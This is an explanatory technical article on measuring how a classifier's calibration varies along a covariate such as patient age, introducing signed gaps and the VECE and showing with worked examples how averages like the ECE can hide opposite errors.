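# Measuring how a model's calibration varies with a continuous feature or metadata variable

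## Calibration, and how an average can hide a pattern

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as emails that are spam and emails that are not, or patients with and without heart disease. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. Analysts usually check it by computing one number over all their cases, and that number can look excellent even when the model's probabilities are too high for young people and too low for old people.

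Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found this pattern in a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease from patient records. They first applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a model's probabilities to fit observed outcomes. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average difference between stated probability and actual accuracy among cases with similar probabilities, was then only 0.74%. But calibration varied with the patients' age. For younger patients, the network was right more often than its probabilities implied, by five percentage points or more, and for older patients it was right clearly less often than they implied. At age 45, for instance, it was right about 79% of the time, while its average stated probability was 76%. The average size of this gap over the ages in the data, which Kelly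 and Smyth call VECE, was 2.04%.

### Confidence, accuracy and held-out data

The network outputs a probability of disease for each patient and predicts "disease" if that probability is above one half and "no disease" if it is below. The *confidence*, written *s*, is the probability the network assigns to its predicted answer. Patients with disease probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore both have a confidence of 0.8, and confidence never falls below 0.5 because there are only two possible answers. *Accuracy* is the share of predicted answers that are correct.

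A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *s*, a share *s* of the answers given with that confidence is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. Calibration can only be judged over many predictions. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, illustrate this with the UK Met Office's explanation that one dry day does not refute an 80% chance of rain, but that over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

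Medical papers mostly speak of predicted risk, the probability of the disease or event, and of overestimating or underestimating it. When the predicted risk is below one half, a model that overestimates the risk is underconfident in its predicted answer, and one that underestimates the risk is overconfident. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk and only 20% of them fall ill. The model overestimated their risk, but it was underconfident, because it predicted "no disease" with 70% confidence and was right 80% of the time. Most risks in screening are far below one half, so a reader who moves between papers that report risk and papers that report confidence has to flip the sign of the calibration error.

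All these comparisons need *held-out data*, which are cases that played no part in building the model. A model fits its training records better than new ones, so its accuracy on them is misleadingly high. Kelly and Smyth divided their 70,000 patient records into 49,000 for training, 6,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing.

### The reliability diagram and the ECE

Few cases share exactly the same confidence, so analysts group them into confidence ranges, called bins, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy within each bin. A *reliability diagram* plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points on the diagonal show that average confidence equals accuracy. Points above it show underconfidence, and points below it show overconfidence.

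Weather forecasters have made this comparison for over a century, with the probability of rain in place of the confidence. In their survey, Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, which puts that point above the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues find that the general pattern remains when they merge the ten bins into five, but they judge that too much of it is lost with two. Very narrow bins each hold too few cases to estimate a proportion reliably.

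The ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{Acc}_b - \text{Conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total across all bins. The following figures for 1,000 held-out patients are invented.

| Confidence range | Patients | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
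|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.65 | 300 | 0.60 | 183 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| 0.65–0.85 | 400 | 0.75 | 296 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 300 | 0.90 | 273 | 0.91 | +0.01 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1%. This is good compared with the values Guo and colleagues found for the uncorrected neural networks they tested, which were typically between 4% and 10%.

### How opposite errors cancel

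Now suppose that half of the patients in each bin are under 55 and half are older, and that the two halves have the same average confidence. The totals in the table above are compatible with this split:

| Average confidence | Accuracy, under 55 | Accuracy, 55 and over | Accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.66 (99 of 150) | 0.56 (84 of 150) | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 (158 of 200) | 0.69 (138 of 200) | 0.74 |
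| 0.90 | 0.96 (144 of 150) | 0.86 (129 of 150) | 0.91 |

Among the younger patients, the model is right 401 times out of 500, about 80%, at an average confidence of 75%. Among the older patients, it is right 351 times out of 500, about 70%, at the same average confidence. The model's average confidence is off by roughly five points in each group, yet the ECE is still 1%.

The absolute value in the formula stops an overconfident bin from offsetting an underconfident one. But the formula pools everyone in a bin before taking the absolute value, so the extra correct answers among the young make up for the shortfall among the old.

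Errors cancel in an average only when some are overestimates and others are underestimates. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested three heart-risk models on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and found that calibration worsened with age. But the models mostly overestimated risk, and their overall calibration was also poor, so checking the average would have revealed a problem. The risk tool CRISK is a closer clinical parallel to Kelly and Smyth's network. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* reports some underprediction of risk in younger women and modest overprediction in older women. For women of all ages together, it reports some overprediction at the higher predicted risks.

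### What score-based recalibration does

The common remedy for poor calibration is to adjust the model's outputs without changing the model. The analyst fits a small second model, called a calibrator, that converts the classifier's output into a corrected probability. *Probability calibration*, from the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends fitting the calibrator on data separate from the training data. The classifier performs better on its training data than on new data, so a calibrator fitted to the training data would return probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

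Three calibrators are common in the literature. A neural network with two possible answers first computes an unbounded number *z*, the logit, which the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts to a probability of disease between 0 and 1.

Platt scaling replaces σ(*z*) with σ(*az* + *b*). The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to maximize the likelihood of the outcomes in the calibration data. A value of *a* between 0 and 1 shrinks each patient's logit towards zero, and *b* shifts every logit by the same amount.

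Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, *T*. Values above 1 lower all confidences and values below 1 raise them, while the predicted answers stay the same. It also works with many categories. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Beta calibration has three parameters and works directly on the probability *p* of disease, returning σ(*a* ln *p* − *b* ln(1 − *p*) + *c*). Since *a* and *b* can differ, the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, it returns *p* unchanged. Silva Filho and colleagues count that as an advantage over the logistic curve of Platt scaling, which they say spoils a model that was already calibrated. Their objection applies when the curve takes probabilities as input, but Platt scaling can also leave a calibrated model unchanged if it takes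 logits, as in the version of Guo and colleagues, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

None of these calibrators receives the patient's age. The network may well have used age to compute its output, but the calibrator receives only that output. If the network gives a woman of 40 and a woman of 65 the same disease probability of 0.75, any curve the analyst fits will give them the same corrected probability. In the middle row of the invented data, the network's answers are right for 79% of the younger patients and 69% of the older ones. A calibrator fitted to the pooled cases will give both groups about 74%, which is five points too low for the younger patients and five too high for the older ones, and any adjustment that helps one group hurts the other. A more flexible curve or more calibration data would not change this.

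Recalibration can produce the two-sided pattern. If a model is overconfident at every age, and most overconfident for the old, a curve that lowers confidence until the pooled average is right will leave the model underconfident for the young and still overconfident for the old. Kelly and Smyth tried some calibrators that take age as a second input.

### What it means for a decision about one patient

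*Calibration* (2019), by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that British doctors have used. The models are about equally good at separating patients who go on to have an event from those who do not. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated on two million patients, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Overestimated risk leads to overtreatment and underestimated risk to undertreatment. A model whose error changes sign with age can cause both, in different age groups, and this cannot be seen from its average error.

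Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish moderate calibration, in which predicted risks match observed proportions as in a perfect reliability diagram, from strong calibration, in which they match for every combination of patient characteristics. They prove that moderate calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions, which is a serious argument that a pattern hidden by the average matters less than it seems. They also call strong calibration unrealistic, and they are surely right, since no dataset is large enough to check every combination. But the guarantee requires moderate calibration in the population where the model is used. The invented model above is close to moderately calibrated for all 1,000 patients together, but is off by about five points for the 500 older ones. A doctor nearly always knows the patient's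 age and has little reason to prefer a figure averaged over all ages. Checking calibration along one variable is more demanding than checking moderate calibration and far less demanding than checking strong calibration.

### A continuous variable and a few named groups

Auditors who look past the overall average often compare groups, such as men and women. Sex is usually recorded in categories, but comparing patients by age in this way requires choosing where to divide them. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the winning model of a skin-cancer detection contest on two image datasets. When they compared how well it separated melanomas from harmless lesions in different groups, they split patients at age 50 in one dataset and 65 in the other, so a 57-year-old counts as old in one and young in the other. They tested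 calibration with a method that needs no cut points. Apart from the predicted risk itself, age was the feature most strongly tied to miscalibration in both datasets.

Where patients are split by age can determine whether an audit detects miscalibration. Suppose patients are spread evenly between ages 30 and 70, and a model's accuracy minus its confidence falls linearly from +8 points at age 30 to −8 at age 70. A split at 50 gives an average of +4 for the younger group and −4 for the older group. A split at 65 gives the younger group an average of only +1, which would pass most audits, although the group includes 30-year-olds at +8 and 64-year-olds at nearly −6. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes that two groups can never reveal a non-linear relationship. For example, if a model is overconfident for middle-aged patients and underconfident for the youngest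 and oldest, a split in the middle may show no gap in either group.

Finer groups reduce the problem but do not remove it. In an example from *Fair Enough?* (2023), applicants under 30 fare no worse than those over 60, but applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out more generally, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, that calibration for a protected group as a whole does not protect a subpopulation within it, even one that is easy to identify.

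Groups are easier to explain to patients and policymakers, as *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* acknowledges, but they discard information. *Individual participant data meta-analysis to examine interactions* cites a study of exercise in pregnancy in which splitting body mass index into two categories lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. That study examined differences in treatment effect, so the figure may not apply to calibration. In both cases, though, information is lost because the analysis treats a person just below the cut as completely different from a person just above it, and as identical to everyone else on the same side.

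## What to compare: accuracy and average confidence at each value

To audit a model's calibration along age, an analyst compares two curves, the model's accuracy at each age and its average confidence at that age. Statisticians call a variable in this role a *covariate*. Kelly and Smyth write it as *V* and its value as *v*. The covariate can be an input to the model, a fact about each case that the model never received, or a number computed from the input, such as the length of a text.

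### The two curves and the gap between them

Let *ŷ* be the model's predicted answer and *y* the true one. The two curves are

$$\text{Acc}(v) = P(\hat{y} = y \mid V = v), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s \mid v] = \int s \, p(s \mid v)\, ds$$

Acc(45) is the share of the model's predictions that are correct among all 45-year-olds, whatever their weight or blood pressure. E[*s*|45] is the model's mean confidence for those same people. This mean usually differs from the confidence the model would give one person with the average measurements of a 45-year-old, so it has to be calculated from the individual predictions.

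The *signed gap* is the difference between the two:

$$g(v) = \text{Acc}(v) - \mathbb{E}[s \mid v]$$

A positive gap means the model is underconfident at *v*, and a negative gap means it is overconfident. Kelly and Smyth instead plot actual error (one minus accuracy) and predicted error (one minus average confidence). This reverses the order of the curves but keeps the distance between them the same, so the model is underconfident where predicted error is above actual error.

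The signed gap at *v* is also the average residual of the cases with that value. A case's *residual* is its correctness (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not) minus its confidence. At confidence 0.8, a correct answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. An auditor therefore needs only two columns of data, the residual and the covariate.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) averages residuals with the same sign convention, but conditions on the whole input *x* instead of one variable. The signed gap at age 45 is the average of this quantity over all inputs from 45-year-olds. The whole-input version is more detailed but much harder to measure. As *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) points out, a single labelled example does not reveal the true chance that the model is right on that input. Two patients rarely share every measurement,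 but a large dataset has many patients of the same age.

Three summaries follow from the signed gap. Kelly and Smyth define the *variable-based calibration error* at *v* as its absolute size, and the VECE as the average of that size over the distribution of the covariate:

$$\text{VCE}(v) = \lvert g(v) \rvert, \qquad \text{VECE} = \mathbb{E}[\text{VCE}(V)] = \int p(v)\, \lvert g(v) \rvert \, dv$$

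The *worst-case gap* is VCE(*v*\*), where *v*\* is the value at which VCE is largest. It corresponds to the maximum calibration error that Guo and colleagues describe for confidence bins and recommend for high-risk applications.

If the analyst sorts the cases into ranges of *V*, the VECE has the same formula as the ECE, with these ranges in place of ranges of confidence. The ECE is the special case in which *V* is the confidence itself.

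The VECE and the worst-case gap can rank variables differently. Kelly and Smyth trained a network on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and recalibrated it with beta calibration. Years of education had the highest VECE (9.95%, against 9.59% for age), but age had a larger worst-case gap (23.44%, against 20.13%). Rare values have little effect on the VECE, so a 20-point gap that affects 1% of people adds only 0.2 points. The worst-case gap doesn't depend on how many people it affects, and it often occurs where the data are thinnest and the estimate is least reliable.

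### A running example

Suppose a model makes predictions for 10,000 people in five age bands of equal size, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80.

| Age | Cases | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,720 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| 40–49 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,660 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| 50–59 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
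| 60–69 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,540 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| 70–79 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,480 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.80 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Take these accuracies as the true ones, leaving aside for now that an analyst has to estimate them from data. Since all confidences are equal, the reliability diagram has a single point, at 0.80 on both axes, and the ECE is 0. The VECE is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.06}{5} = 0.036$$

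or 3.6%. The worst-case gap is 0.06, and it occurs at both ends of the age range.

These averages depend on who is in the data. Suppose a clinic sees only people over 60, half from each of the two oldest bands, and the model's accuracy and signed gap at each age stay the same. The model is then right 75.5% of the time at a confidence of 80%, so its ECE and VECE are both 4.5%. The clinic could work out this figure for its own patients if an audit published the gap at each age, but not from the original ECE of 0 and VECE of 3.6% alone.

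### Keeping the sign until the last step

Taking absolute values early discards the direction of the error, so users can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its stated confidence. It can also give the wrong gap when groups are merged. The signed gap of a merged group is the weighted average of the signed gaps of its parts, so the gap for the four youngest bands together is (0.06 + 0.03 + 0 − 0.03)/4 = +0.015. Averaging their absolute gaps instead gives 0.03, twice the true size.

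Merging groups never raises the VECE, and lowers it only if their gaps have opposite signs. With one cut at age 70, the two groups have gaps of +0.015 and −0.06, and the VECE falls from 0.036 to 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.024. With one cut at 55 that splits the middle band evenly, the gaps are +0.036 and −0.036, so the VECE stays at 0.036, but the worst-case gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.036. An analyst who keeps the signed gaps can see which merges would lower the VECE.

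Sampling noise is another reason to keep the sign. Random errors above and below the true gap tend to offset each other in a signed average, but they add up in an average of absolute values.

It is possible to go too far and never take the absolute value at all. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, define a signed ECE by dropping the absolute value from the usual formula:

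$$\text{sECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{Acc}_b - \text{Conf}_b)$$

The weighted accuracies add up to the overall accuracy and the weighted confidences to the overall average confidence, so the weighted sum of signed gaps is the same for any set of bins, along any variable. It equals the *overall gap*, *G*, between accuracy and average confidence across all cases, which is 0 in the running example. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that a low signed error can reflect either good calibration or errors that cancel, and suggests reporting the signed error together with the ordinary ECE.

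Seligmann and colleagues do report both. They consider cancellation a minor issue because the signed and unsigned errors in their experiments were usually almost the same size. Most of their models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. But they compared errors across confidence bins. The model in the running example would also pass their check, since its signed and unsigned ECE are both 0, even though all of its errors cancel along age. Their finding is therefore good evidence only about cancellation along confidence.

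An auditor who wants only two or three numbers can average the positive and negative gaps separately. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the ordinary calibration error into an underconfident and an overconfident part in this way. (The V in their title stands for "variational", and their V-ECE is a method of estimating the ordinary calibration error, unrelated to the VECE.) The same split works along a covariate. Let *U* be the average of the gap where it is positive, counting all other cases as 0, and let *O* be the average size of the gap where it is negative, again counting all other cases as 0. Then

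$$\text{VECE} = U + O, \qquad G = U - O$$

and therefore

$$U = \frac{\text{VECE} + G}{2}, \qquad O = \frac{\text{VECE} - G}{2}$$

The VECE and the overall gap together determine both parts, *U* and *O*. In the running example, *U* and *O* are both 0.018. If the VECE were still 0.036 but the overall gap were −0.036, *U* would be 0, and the model would not be underconfident at any age.

### How far the ECE and the VECE can differ

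Neither the ECE nor the VECE can be smaller than the absolute overall gap. The overall gap is the average of the signed gaps, and the size of an average is never larger than the average of the sizes:

$$\lvert G \rvert = \lvert \mathbb{E}[g(V)] \rvert \le \mathbb{E}[\lvert g(V) \rvert] = \text{VECE}$$

Replacing *V* with the confidence gives the same bound for the ECE. The bound also holds exactly for binned estimates if the bins cover all the cases, so it can be used to check published figures. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time at an average confidence of 95%, its binned VECE on the same data must be at least 5%, so a reported value of 3% must be a mistake.

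The VECE equals this minimum when the signed gap never changes sign. Kelly and Smyth use this fact to show when the two measures agree. They call a model consistently overconfident along *V* if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy at every value of *V*, and they define consistent underconfidence in the same way. If a model errs in one direction throughout, both along *V* and along the confidence, its ECE and VECE are equal. To prove it for an underconfident model, drop the absolute values, which change nothing because all the gaps are positive:

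$$\text{VECE} = \int p(v)\,\big(\text{Acc}(v) - \mathbb{E}[s \mid v]\big)\, dv = P(\hat{y} = y) - \mathbb{E}[s]$$

The same step turns the ECE into P(*ŷ* = *y*) − E[*s*], and both equal the overall gap between accuracy and average confidence. For an overconfident model, the signs are reversed.

The census network illustrates the theorem. Before recalibration, its ECE and its VECE for age were both 20.67%. Its accuracy was 79.1%, so its average confidence must have been about 99.8%, which fits Kelly and Smyth's description of its confidence as close to 100% at all ages. After beta calibration, the ECE was 1.65% and the VECE 9.59%. The overall gap cannot have been more than 1.65 points in either direction, so *U* and *O* must each have been at least (9.59 − 1.65)/2, or about 4 points. Taken at face value, these two estimates are enough to show that the recalibrated model was substantially underconfident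 at some ages and overconfident at others. The age plot also shows this, with overconfidence from about 35 to 65 and underconfidence outside that range.

When the errors change sign, the ECE can be 0 while the VECE is large. Kelly and Smyth prove that for *K* possible answers there are models with an ECE of 0 and a VECE of 0.5 − 1/(2*K*). For example, suppose a model with two possible answers has a confidence of 0.75 everywhere, and its accuracy is 1 on one half of the range of *V* and 0.5 on the other half. The overall accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE is 0. But the accuracy is 0.25 above the confidence on one half and 0.25 below it on the other, so the VECE is 0.25.

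For *K* answers, the confidence is halfway between 1/*K* and 1, and the accuracy is 1 on one half and 1/*K* on the other. Both gaps then have the size

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$$

This is 0.45 with ten answers and approaches 0.5 as *K* grows. Kelly and Smyth prove the result by spreading the confidences over a narrow interval and letting its width shrink to zero, but using a single confidence value gives the result directly.

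Kelly and Smyth describe 0.25 as the largest possible difference for two answers, but their proof shows only that a difference of 0.25 can occur, and larger ones are possible. Suppose a two-answer model has a confidence of 0.6 everywhere, is right on 60% of cases and wrong on the other 40%, and *V* separates the two groups. Its ECE is 0, and its VECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Such a model would be strange, because reversing its answers in the second group would make it perfect. If the confidence is the same everywhere and the accuracy never falls below that of a random guess, the maximum is indeed 0.5 − 1/(2*K*).

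Conversely, Kelly and Smyth construct models with a VECE of 0 and an ECE of 0.5 − 1/(2*K*), where *K* is the number of possible answers. For example, with two possible answers, a model could have a confidence of 0.5 on half of the cases at every value of *V* and 1 on the other half, and be right 75% of the time in each half. Its average confidence and accuracy would then both be 0.75 at every value, so the VECE would be 0. But its accuracy would be 25 points too high for a confidence of 0.5 and 25 points too low for a confidence of 1, so the ECE would be 0.25.

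A milder version occurred in one of their experiments, where a language model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 3.04% but its VECE for review length was only 0.64%. A low VECE therefore shows only that average confidence is close to accuracy at each value of that covariate. Any covariate unrelated to both confidence and correctness, such as a randomly assigned case number, has a VECE equal to the absolute gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, however badly the model is calibrated otherwise. An audit needs to report both the ECE and the VECE, and even together they can miss errors that appear only when cases are grouped by confidence and covariate at once.

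### The predicted answer and the probability of a class

So far, the gap has concerned the model's confidence in its own predicted answer. Many people who use a model want to know about the probability of one particular class, such as the disease, whether or not the model predicts it. Let *p* be the predicted probability of disease, and let *y* now be 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for those who do not. The *class-probability gap* at *v* is

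$$h(v) = P(y = 1 \mid V = v) - \mathbb{E}[p \mid v]$$

A negative value means that the model overstates the risk. The gap *g*(*v*) is the *predicted-answer gap*, and it can be zero when *h*(*v*) is not. Suppose that the patients of a certain age fall into two equal halves:

| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk | Predicted answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.8 | 0.7 | Disease | 0.8 | 0.7 |
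| Second half | 0.2 | 0.1 | No disease | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.4 | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model overstates every patient's risk by 0.1, but its overconfident "disease" answers and underconfident "no disease" answers cancel out. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the predicted-answer gap is zero.

For a single case, the two residuals differ at most in sign. When the predicted answer is "disease", its residual is *y* − *p*. When it is "no disease", its residual is (1 − *y*) − (1 − *p*) = −(*y* − *p*). If all the predicted risks at a given age lie on the same side of one half, the two gaps have the same size, and the auditor only has to check the sign. The gaps can differ in size only where the predicted risks lie on both sides, which is likely in diagnosis. For example, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888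 Austrian patients with chest pain, of whom 44% had the disease.

The class-probability gap can also be zero when the predicted-answer gap is not. If the true risks in the table were 0.7 and 0.3, the average predicted and true risks would both be 0.5, but the model would be right only 70% of the time at 80% confidence.

The name "ECE" is used for both ways of measuring calibration. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the original version was for two classes and grouped cases by the probability of one fixed class. Researchers later changed it to use the confidence in the chosen class so that it would work with many classes. For the model in the table, the later version gives an ECE of 0, because every confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy is also 0.8. The original version gives 0.1, because both predicted risks are off by 0.1. ECEs from two papers are therefore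 comparable only if both papers use the same version.

When there are only two classes, calibration of the predicted answer is equivalent to calibration of each class if one checks the "disease" and "no disease" predictions separately. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, and their wording implies this separate check, but the formula they print pools all predictions with the same confidence. The equivalence is false for that formula, as the table above shows.

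Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue for checking calibration separately for each predicted answer. In their example, a model predicts one disease for each patient, always with probability 0.6. The prediction is correct for 20% of the patients predicted to have disease A and for all of those predicted to have disease B. If the two groups are the same size, the accuracy is 60% and the ECE is 0, although the probability is off by 0.4 for every patient. Patients know which disease the model predicted for them, so an average over both diseases is of no use to them.

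They found a weaker form of the same problem in an image classifier with ten categories. Among its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, average confidence and accuracy differed by about one point. But when it predicted one category, as it did for about 8% of the test images, the gap was about five points. The predicted answer is a covariate with only a few values, and checking calibration separately for each one is an easy way to catch the cancellation in the table.

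Comparing observed and predicted outcomes along a variable predates the work on classifiers. SAS's *ODS Graphics Template Modification* describes marginal model plots, which Cook and Weisberg proposed in 1997. Each plot covers one input variable and has one smooth curve through the observed outcomes and another through the model's predictions. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the vertical distance between the curves is the class-probability gap.

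### Which gap to use for which decision

The class-probability gap is the right one when people act once the risk of a particular outcome passes a threshold. The predicted answer always switches at a probability of one half, but the best threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of error is. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold should be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2.

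American guidelines recommend that doctors consider preventive treatment for certain adults with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%, according to the review *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*. If a man's predicted risk is 10%, the model predicts "no event" with 90% confidence, but his doctor will still consider treatment. That decision should depend on whether his true risk is 10% or closer to 5%.

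The size of the class-probability gap at a given age does not determine how many decisions it affects. The same review found that models overestimated risk most for people at high risk, and noted that this does not change who gets treatment if those people are already past the threshold. The overestimate may still change the dose or how worried the patient is. A gap of five points is most harmful for patients near the threshold, and checking whether it occurs there requires grouping patients by predicted risk as well as age.

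The predicted-answer gap is the right one for deciding whether to rely on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a diagnostic network that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence. Suppose a hospital uses the model in the running example and wants a doctor to review every case in which the model has less than a 78% chance of being right, so it sends the doctor every case with reported confidence below 78%. The model reports 80% for everyone, so the doctor reviews no cases. The doctor should have reviewed all 4,000 people aged 60 and over, for whom the model is right only 77% or 74% of the time.

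With many classes, the predicted-answer gap is more practical to plot because it is a single curve, while the class-probability gap has one curve per class. At any value of the covariate, the class-probability gaps add up to zero because the predicted and true probabilities each add up to 1. If the model understates the risk of one disease at age 70, it must overstate the probability of something else. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that the right action can depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. A skin-lesion classifier may be well calibrated in its most likely diagnosis at every age and still understate the probability of melanoma in old patients when melanoma is its second guess. For biopsy decisions, the auditor should therefore plot the gap for melanoma.

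An auditor who does not know how people will use the model should compute both gaps. This takes little extra work if the model's full probabilities are available. One column holds the residual of the predicted answer, and another holds the outcome minus the predicted probability of the class of interest.

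## Choosing the variable, and what a gap along it means

An auditor can compare the same residuals against any covariate, but what a gap means depends on where the covariate comes from. It may be a model input, a function of the input, or metadata. Auditors sometimes also use quantities that become known only after the prediction, and some of these show a gap even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

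| Covariate | Examples | What a real gap along it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | Age, years of education | The model uses its input badly |
| Function of the input | Text length, distance from other data | The model uses its input badly |
| Metadata the model never received | Hospital site, date, annotators' reaction time | The model lacks information, uses its input badly, or both |
| Quantity known only after the prediction | Response length, tumour size, share of attempts that succeeded | Possibly nothing, if the quantity depends on the outcome |

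### Inputs and functions of the input

A model that reports the true probability of being right given its inputs has no gap along any of those inputs, or along anything computed from them. To prove this, let *X* be the full input, let *s*(*X*) = P(*ŷ* = *y* | *X*), and let *V* be any function of *X*. Then

$$\text{Acc}(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\hat{y} = y \mid X) \,\big|\, V = v\big] = \mathbb{E}[s(X) \mid V = v]$$

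so *g*(*v*) = 0 at every *v*. The first equality is the tower rule, which allows one to average within small groups first and then average over the groups. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time for half of all 45-year-olds and 60% of the time for the other half. It is then right for 75% of 45-year-olds, and if it reports 0.9 and 0.6, its average confidence is also 75%. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, use the same rule to prove that the true probability given the inputs and a group attribute is calibrated for every group.

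A real gap along age or text length shows that the model could have given better probabilities using the input it already had. For example, Kelly and Smyth's review classifier received only the text of each review, which determines the review's length, yet it was still overconfident on very short reviews after beta calibration.

Distance from other data is also a function of the input, once the network and the other data are fixed. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured each image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out set, using the features in the network's next-to-last layer. Across 504 public image classifiers, they compared isolated images with images in crowded regions, matched for similar confidence. Most of the classifiers were right less often on the isolated images, and the difference was statistically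 significant in over 80% of them (72% after correcting for the number of tests). Overfitting may be the cause, since accuracy on isolated images was about 32 points higher in training than in validation, compared with less than one point higher in crowded regions.

Such gaps are avoidable in principle, and sometimes in practice. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same census data that Kelly and Smyth used. They compared groups defined by age, education and working hours at each level of predicted score, and the groups' confidence intervals overlapped at all or most levels. Kelly and Smyth's network still had a large VECE for age after recalibration. Overlapping intervals are weaker evidence than a measured gap near zero, but the comparison suggests that the network's gap came from the model rather than the data.

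### Metadata the model never received

Suppose a model reads blood test results and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Let *V* be the delay between drawing the blood and testing it, which the model is not given and which cannot be inferred from the results. The model is right 90% of the time on the half of the samples with the shortest delays and 50% of the time on the other half.

For any set of blood results, the chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The model reports this probability, which is correct given its inputs, so its ECE is 0. But the signed gap is +0.2 for short delays and −0.2 for long ones, so the VECE is 0.2. The model could not remove this gap by using the blood results better, because it isn't given the delay.

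Xiong and colleagues use the same numbers, a confidence of 0.7 and accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9, in an example of errors that cancel. Their two groups differ in distance from other data, which anyone can compute from the input, so the miscalibration in their example is a flaw in the model.

Most metadata are partly related to the inputs, so a gap along them can have both causes. Let *c*(*x*) be the true probability that the model is right given input *x*, and let *c*(*x*, *v*) be that probability given the covariate as well. Then

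$$g(v) = \mathbb{E}[c(X, v) - c(X) \mid V = v] + \mathbb{E}[c(X) - s(X) \mid V = v]$$

The first term is due to missing information and the second to poor use of the input. An auditor can estimate the second by fitting a flexible model to predict the residual from the inputs alone, then averaging its predictions on new cases at each value of *V*.

The first term is zero when the covariate adds no information about correctness beyond what is in the input. This may nearly hold for annotators' reaction time, the metadata that Kelly and Smyth examined for an image classifier. People presumably take longer on blurred or ambiguous images, and the classifier receives the same images. A gap along reaction time could therefore come mostly from the classifier's poor use of the image.

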